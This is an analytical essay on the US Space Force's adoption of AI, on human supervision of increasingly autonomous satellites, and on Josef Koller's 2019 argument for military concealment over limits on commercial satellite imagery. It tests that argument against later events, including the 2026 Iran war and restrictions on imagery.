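The Department of the Air Force (2026), which includes the Space Force, puts more emphasis on speed in its AI strategy. The department wants testers to produce enough evidence for "a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment". Its data and AI board is to move from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", and a higher Pentagon board can waive requirements not set by statute.

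The strategy also requires trustworthiness in proportion to the mission's risk, so it doesn't tell officials to skip testing. But they still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and neither the strategy nor the brief gives them a number. Asking which technique a product uses fits easily into a fast schedule, while finding out whether the product works takes longer.

### Training the workforce

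Frakes and colleagues say that the next generation of workers must learn to use AI tools effectively. They mention that NASA uses generative AI, which produces new text, images or designs, to develop parts for missions. They do not say what workers should learn or how an employer could tell whether the training worked.

The brief's account of generative AI was partly out of date on publication. It describes the technology as "projected to assist" with routine work such as weekly reports. But the Air Force Research Laboratory had released a chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024, and Guardians (members of the Space Force) soon began using it for performance reviews and other reports. The brief itself cites the source for this, Air & Space Forces Magazine's February 2025 article *USSF Paused AI Adoption in '23; Now It's Looking to Automate Ops*.

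In 2026 the Department of the Air Force went further and adopted GenAI.mil, a Pentagon-wide service, as its generative AI platform, Perez reported for MeriTalk. In September the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the service alongside Google's Gemini, according to the Air Force Personnel Center.

The brief also gives an outdated cost for training a large language model, "millions of dollars". Space Systems Command now puts the cost of foundation models in the hundreds of millions. The brief's main example of generative AI in space is a 2024 experiment on the International Space Station, meant to show that a language model could help astronauts solve problems without sending large data sets to Earth. The brief contains little about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

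The Department of the Air Force has more detailed training plans, which include basic AI literacy for all personnel, certificates at several levels, and skills in managing agents for advanced staff. It also warns against leaving AI to the IT department, because using it well requires knowledge of the work. That is sensible for space, since someone who writes good chatbot prompts may not know whether a model's warning about a satellite battery is plausible.

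Training will matter more if each person has to supervise more satellites. According to Defense One's *Space Force's 2040 vision* (2026), the Space Force's planning document for 2040 calls for a larger service overall, but satellite control units could see a "net decrease in dedicated personnel" as automation reduces crews' work.

### Human supervision of satellites

Frakes and colleagues leave open the question of when a human-on-the-loop (a supervisor who can step in) will still be necessary. The notes for their podcast episode say that people must explore "technology questions" to create more trust.

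The case for delegating faster starts with the growing number of satellites. The United States has about 12,000 in operation, and Space Force planners think it could have 30,000 or more by 2040, according to Defense One. Seth Whitworth, then a senior Space Force data official, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he once operated a single satellite while a colleague beside him operated another. He said that arrangement cannot continue because there will be "too many satellites, not enough Guardians".

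Halliwell (2026), a former chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, makes a similar argument in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*. He thinks AI will soon be able to help run constellations that are becoming too large for people to manage, and asks whether the industry will let it. He would still have humans supervise the fleet and step in when necessary, so he disagrees with the Center mostly about how soon and how much to delegate.

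Some companies already plan to use far fewer operators. White (2026) reported from a small-satellite conference that Eutelsat planned to go from more than 50 operators to five, although customers did not yet fully trust the approach.

Supervision saves labor only if people do not have to check everything. Suppose a fleet of 500 satellites needs ten decisions per satellite each day, and a person takes five minutes to check each one. Checking all 5,000 would take about 417 hours a day, or 52 eight-hour shifts. If the AI referred only 2 percent of them to a person, checking would take a little over eight hours. Safety would then depend on whether the AI referred the right 2 percent, which is why Slingerland and Perry's test for unfamiliar inputs matters so much.

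Another argument concerns speed. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a June 2026 essay in The Space Review, describes a hypothetical early warning satellite with seconds to escape an approaching threat. A radio signal takes about 0.12 seconds to travel between the ground and a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, so a warning and a reply spend roughly a quarter of a second in transit. For a satellite in that orbit, the delay comes mainly from people studying the threat and getting approval, not from the "massive light-time delay" the essay cites.

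The essay is more persuasive about jamming. If an enemy cuts the link, nobody on the ground can approve anything, and the satellite must either act on instructions it already has or do nothing. The essay proposes that the Space Force define in advance which decisions a satellite may make alone, build those limits into its hardware and software, and have it keep a secure record for commanders to review once the link returns. The proposal answers part of the Center's question without requiring perfect AI, and the rules would be just as useful for satellites that run on conventional software.

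The Space Force has moved quickly on AI in offices and more slowly in orbit. In September 2023 it told Guardians to stop using ChatGPT and similar tools, partly because it feared data leaks. A spokesperson called this a "temporary, strategic pause", while one critic, Nicolas Chaillan, argued that any delay risked losing ground to China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. The Space Force later changed course on chatbots, but that is weak evidence about AI on satellites, because a bad maneuver is much harder to correct than a bad performance review.

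By December 2024, the Space Force was experimenting with automated control software on test satellites in orbit. Two months later, Whitworth said discussions continued about which satellite operations to automate and how far to trust the technology. Frakes and colleagues cite the article that quotes him for their claim that the Space Force is separating work suited to AI from cases that should always have a human-on-the-loop. The article supports the first part of that claim but reports no category of work that will always need a human.

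Companies have continued testing in the meantime. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (August 2026) reported a trial of AI pilot software aboard a satellite in low orbit.

In its plans for 2040, the Space Force promises to operate "at machine speed" while keeping "the primacy of human judgment for critical decisions". How much it can leave to machines depends on which decisions count as critical. Choosing which image to send down first is probably not critical, since the satellite can usually send the others later. Approaching a foreign military satellite almost certainly is, because its owner might see this as an attack. An emergency maneuver to avoid a collision is harder to classify, because the satellite could be destroyed while waiting for approval, but moving without approval could endanger a nearby spacecraft.

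## The case for concealment over limits on satellite imagery

In *The Future of Ubiquitous, Real-Time Intelligence* (2019), Josef Koller argues that US forces should get better at hiding from commercial satellites instead of relying on limits on what American companies may photograph. Koller worked at the Center and had earlier advised the Office of the Secretary of Defense on space policy, including commercial imaging.

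Koller uses the term GEOINT Singularity for a world in which everyone has access to real-time, AI-analyzed images. He adapted it from *The Geo-Singularity*, a 2019 industry article in Trajectory Magazine about analysts and machines working together on very large datasets. Koller's version is about public access, which would mean that a military once concerned about a few rival states with spy satellites would have to worry about being observed by anyone.

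### Three trends and an uncertain end point

More satellites are photographing the Earth. By 2019, companies were competing less on image sharpness than on how often they could photograph the same place and whether their sensors could work at night or through cloud. Planet Labs, a California company, already had about 150 small satellites and aimed to image the whole Earth every day.

AI makes the satellite pictures usable. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, predicted that his agency would have a million times more data in about five years and would need eight million analysts within 20 years. Software can do much of the work of searching through the data and can combine different kinds of it. One of Koller's examples is Ursa Space Systems, which buys radar images from satellite operators and uses them to estimate how much oil countries have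 in storage.

The last trend is global connectivity. Faster mobile networks and internet satellites such as Starlink would carry the results to ordinary users.

Koller calls the singularity hypothetical and gives several reasons why it may never arrive. Too few people may want live analysis of the whole world, and it may cost more than an ordinary user can pay. Receiving, analyzing and distributing the data will always take some time. New communication satellites may also shift the digital divide without closing it. He reasonably thinks the trend matters anyway, since a moving force becomes vulnerable well before everyone can watch it live. But that position makes his forecast hard to disprove, and some of his evidence is only what startups plan to do, such as EarthNow's plan for about 500 satellites streaming video.

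### Shutter control and the regulatory paradox

Under US law, anyone who operates a private imaging satellite needs a license from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary of Defense determines which national security concerns the license must address. When Koller wrote, license conditions included a general limit on the sharpness of optical images and a separate limit for images of Israel.

Every license also allowed for shutter control, which let the government, in exceptional circumstances, require a company to stop collecting or distributing images of a particular area at particular times. A request to use this power goes from the military operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the Secretary of Commerce, who notifies the company. Koller calls the process time-consuming, and a unit that needs to move the same night may not be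 able to wait for it.

A faster process would still not cover most of the world's cameras. Shutter control does not apply to foreign companies, foreign governments or high-altitude balloons. It also does not apply to an American firm like Ursa, which has no satellites of its own and can buy images abroad.

Koller's "regulatory paradox" follows from this. To keep the risk of detection steady, the government would have to tighten its rules on US companies as uncontrolled imaging grew elsewhere. That would hurt an industry that national policy is supposed to help. Tighter rules are still tempting because the officials who ask for them lose nothing, and because they create a false sense of security. Koller said "we need a more sustainable answer" in *Could Your Phone Compromise National Security?* (2019), The Aerospace Corporation's announcement of the paper.

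Some invented numbers illustrate the point. Suppose that in a given hour US firms have a 30 percent chance of seeing a site, foreign firms 20 percent and other observers 10 percent, and that these chances are independent. The site escapes notice only if all three miss it:

Chance of being seen = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 50 percent

| Foreign firms' chance | US firms operating | US firms shut off |
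|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 28 percent |
| 50 percent | 69 percent | 55 percent |

Once the foreign chance rises to 50 percent, the site is more exposed with US firms shut off than it used to be with them operating, which illustrates Koller's argument. But shutting them off still lowers the risk by about 14 percentage points, compared with 22 before. The paradox shows that limits lose some of their value over time but still help.

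Concealment would do more in this example. If it halved every observer's chance, the risk in the second row would fall to 39 percent with US firms operating and 29 percent with them shut off. A commander could use both approaches together.

The longer a site stays in place, the more likely it is to be seen. If the chance that someone sees it is 28 percent each hour, the chance that someone sees it at least once in ten hours is about 96 percent. Limits can therefore help protect a brief movement but do little to hide an air base. The real chances are not independent, because cloud blocks every optical satellite overhead at once.

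### Hiding instead

Koller divides countermeasures into passive and active measures. Passive measures make an activity harder to notice or recognize without affecting the satellite, so forces can use them at any time. Active measures interfere with the observation or the data. He would probably reserve them for extreme situations and warns that they may be inappropriate against friendly governments or US companies.

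He thinks concealment has several advantages over regulation. Techniques that work against American commercial satellites will probably also work against foreign military ones, which no US license covers. American companies would be freer to compete. The government could also publish commercial images to support its case without revealing what its own satellites can do.

Koller admits that better concealment may look costly at first but argues that limits on imaging only postpone the cost. He does not estimate either cost. He also cites *The End of Secrecy*, a thesis from 2000 in which an Air Force officer urged the military to build deception into every level of warfare, and says it is unclear how much doctrine had improved since. If the Pentagon had made little progress in almost 20 years, "learn to hide" may be much harder advice to follow than he implies. AI makes it harder still, because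 software that combines data from several sensors may find with one sensor what a force has hidden from another.

### Tests since 2019

The history of radar satellites supported Koller's point about competition. For years the National Reconnaissance Office was the only legal customer for American radar satellites, and European companies came to dominate the world market, according to Breaking Defense's *GEOINT Singularity*. A US industry began to emerge only after the government relaxed its rules.

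In 2020 the Commerce Department adopted a licensing rule with similar reasoning. It sorted satellites into three tiers according to whether comparable images were available elsewhere. Companies faced the lightest conditions and were exempt from shutter control if buyers could get much the same images from sources outside US control. The rule is not good evidence of the Center's influence, because the department had proposed loosening its regulations in May 2019, before the paper came out.

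The war in Ukraine gave the argument mixed support. Before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, commercial satellite images let the public watch Russian forces gather near the border. Yet Ukraine still surprised Russia when its troops crossed into the Kursk region in August 2024. Images can show where troops are without revealing what their commanders intend, so some deception is possible even under constant observation.

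Images from foreign companies mattered too. In 2023 the United States sanctioned Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite operator, for allegedly providing images to the Russian mercenary group Wagner, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima. The company has denied helping Russian fighters. Washington could also cut off a customer without restricting what satellites photographed, as it did in March 2025 when it temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied commercial images.

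The 2026 war with Iran has been a harder test. The United States and Israel attacked in late February. On March 6 Planet began holding back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours, citing the safety of people on the ground, according to AFP's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters on April 4 that Planet would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, at the US government's request.

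Planet told customers in an email, quoted by The Free Press Journal, that all providers had been asked to act "voluntarily". Officials thus seem to have achieved much of the effect of shutter control without an order. The US government is the companies' main customer, as NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) pointed out, so they had a strong reason to agree. Koller's paper discusses limits imposed through licenses and largely overlooks this kind of pressure.

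In early July, Planet restored access to images of almost 800 sites in Iran, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026). US attacks resumed on July 7, and American companies were still limiting images of the region at the start of December.

Chinese companies had no such limits. MizarVision, a firm in Hangzhou, used AI to label aircraft and missile defenses at US bases and posted the results on social media, according to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. China has more than 640 commercial remote sensing satellites, according to its state media. Bill Greer of Common Space, a nonprofit satellite service, told the Journal that Iran was still getting the data it needed while the public lost access.

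This seems to vindicate Koller, though it is uncertain how much the Chinese images helped Iran. According to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*, US defense intelligence cited by ABC News held that Iranian forces used MizarVision's pictures to refine their targeting, and that automatic labeling let them identify equipment in minutes instead of hours. But the officials and experts who spoke to the Post disagreed about whether such tools were a real threat. MizarVision claims it was tracking the US buildup months before the capture of Venezuela's president, yet analysts told the Post that the operation surprised Beijing.

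Limits on Western companies would affect Chinese AI firms more than Koller's argument suggests if those firms depend partly on Western images. Some of MizarVision's posts appear to include images from Airbus and the American company Vantor. Vantor said it sells nothing to Chinese entities, Planet said MizarVision's wartime images did not come from its satellites, and Airbus disputed a congressman's claims about its dealings.

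His prediction about competition has held up better. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) reported that by May, European companies were taking on new business from energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organizations that could no longer get American satellite images.

### When limits are worth having

Limits on imagery can be useful without blinding an enemy. A ship traveling at 25 knots can be about 1,100 kilometers away a day after a satellite photographs it, so a 24-hour delay removes most of the picture's value for targeting. Delay protects moving forces but not fixed sites such as fuel depots, so it gives commanders a reason to move. Asked about adversaries sharing intelligence with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around".

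A company can also start delaying its imagery within days. Concealment requires equipment and training that may take years, so Koller's alternative would not help a base facing an imminent attack.

Another option is to limit who may buy images. Vantor restricts requests for images of areas where US and allied forces are operating, which lets it keep serving other customers elsewhere. The weakness of such limits is that images can be resold. A Dubai distributor that works with a Chinese state-owned operator already advertises that its customers face no export license delays.

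The argument for withholding images indefinitely is weaker. An attacker can use pictures of a damaged base to decide whether to strike again, which might justify delaying their release by more than a day. But outsiders can also use them to check what governments say. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), a summary of a New York Times opinion video, reports that satellite images from early in the war showed US strikes on civilian targets and more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged. The restrictions later spread to Gaza and Lebanon, including areas where US forces are not officially stationed.

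Koller considers the commercial cost of limits but not the risk that a government will misuse them. A government that can request a blackout to protect its troops can also request one to avoid embarrassment, and an informal request leaves the public less to examine than a formal order would. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate imaging companies that hold government contracts. A short, publicly announced delay in releasing images of a defined area would be much easier to defend than an open-ended one.

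### How others used the paper

Breaking Defense obtained the paper before its release and published an exclusive in August 2019. The headline stated that the Pentagon would have "nowhere" to hide, which is more alarming than Koller's message, since he recommends finding better ways to hide. The article also reported that the public would "soon" be able to watch US troop movements, although Koller had left open whether the end point he described was achievable.

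An essay on intelligence reform, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted in *Adapting the Intelligence Community*, also left out his caveats. It used "GEOINT Singularity" to mean a state in which everything on Earth is always visible from above, and predicted that this would come soon. It recommended that intelligence agencies invest heavily in AI to process all the data, while Koller was mainly concerned with the forces shown in the images.

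The mapping trade body IMIA pointed out that the paper acknowledges privacy concerns only briefly. Ordinary people have fewer ways to hide from satellites than an army does.

### International rules

The United States can ask other governments to limit imagery from their satellites, but in 2019 Koller called the diplomatic arrangements for this "largely untested". They have since had at least one public test. According to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026), US officials asked the European Union on May 26, 2026, to delay images from its Copernicus program, whose Sentinel satellites provide free images to anyone. On July 13 the Council of the European Union (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay for images of part of the Gulf of Oman.

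Diplomacy can work, at least between friends, but this request took seven weeks and left a confusing public record. Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared the publication void, but Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found from the satellite data that the delay stayed in place. Williams also identified delays over the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden dating from 2025, and an unannounced one that had covered Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank since March 2026. An EU spokesperson told AFP that such procedures stay confidential unless the Council decides otherwise (*L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient*, 2026).

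On May 8, Washington sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese firms over images that it said had enabled Iranian strikes. One of the firms then used the sanctions in a recruitment advertisement, according to International Business Times UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. An agreement that left out Chinese operators would have the same gap as shutter control, on a larger scale.

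In the Center's 2025 brief on AI, Frakes and colleagues view being watched more favorably. They note that tracking a satellite's usual behavior can help show whether its operator is complying with international norms. AI could pick out an unusual approach to another country's satellite, for example, but governments would first have to agree on how close is too close. They would also need to agree on who may see the evidence, because a government that can withhold the data can prevent others from checking its conduct.
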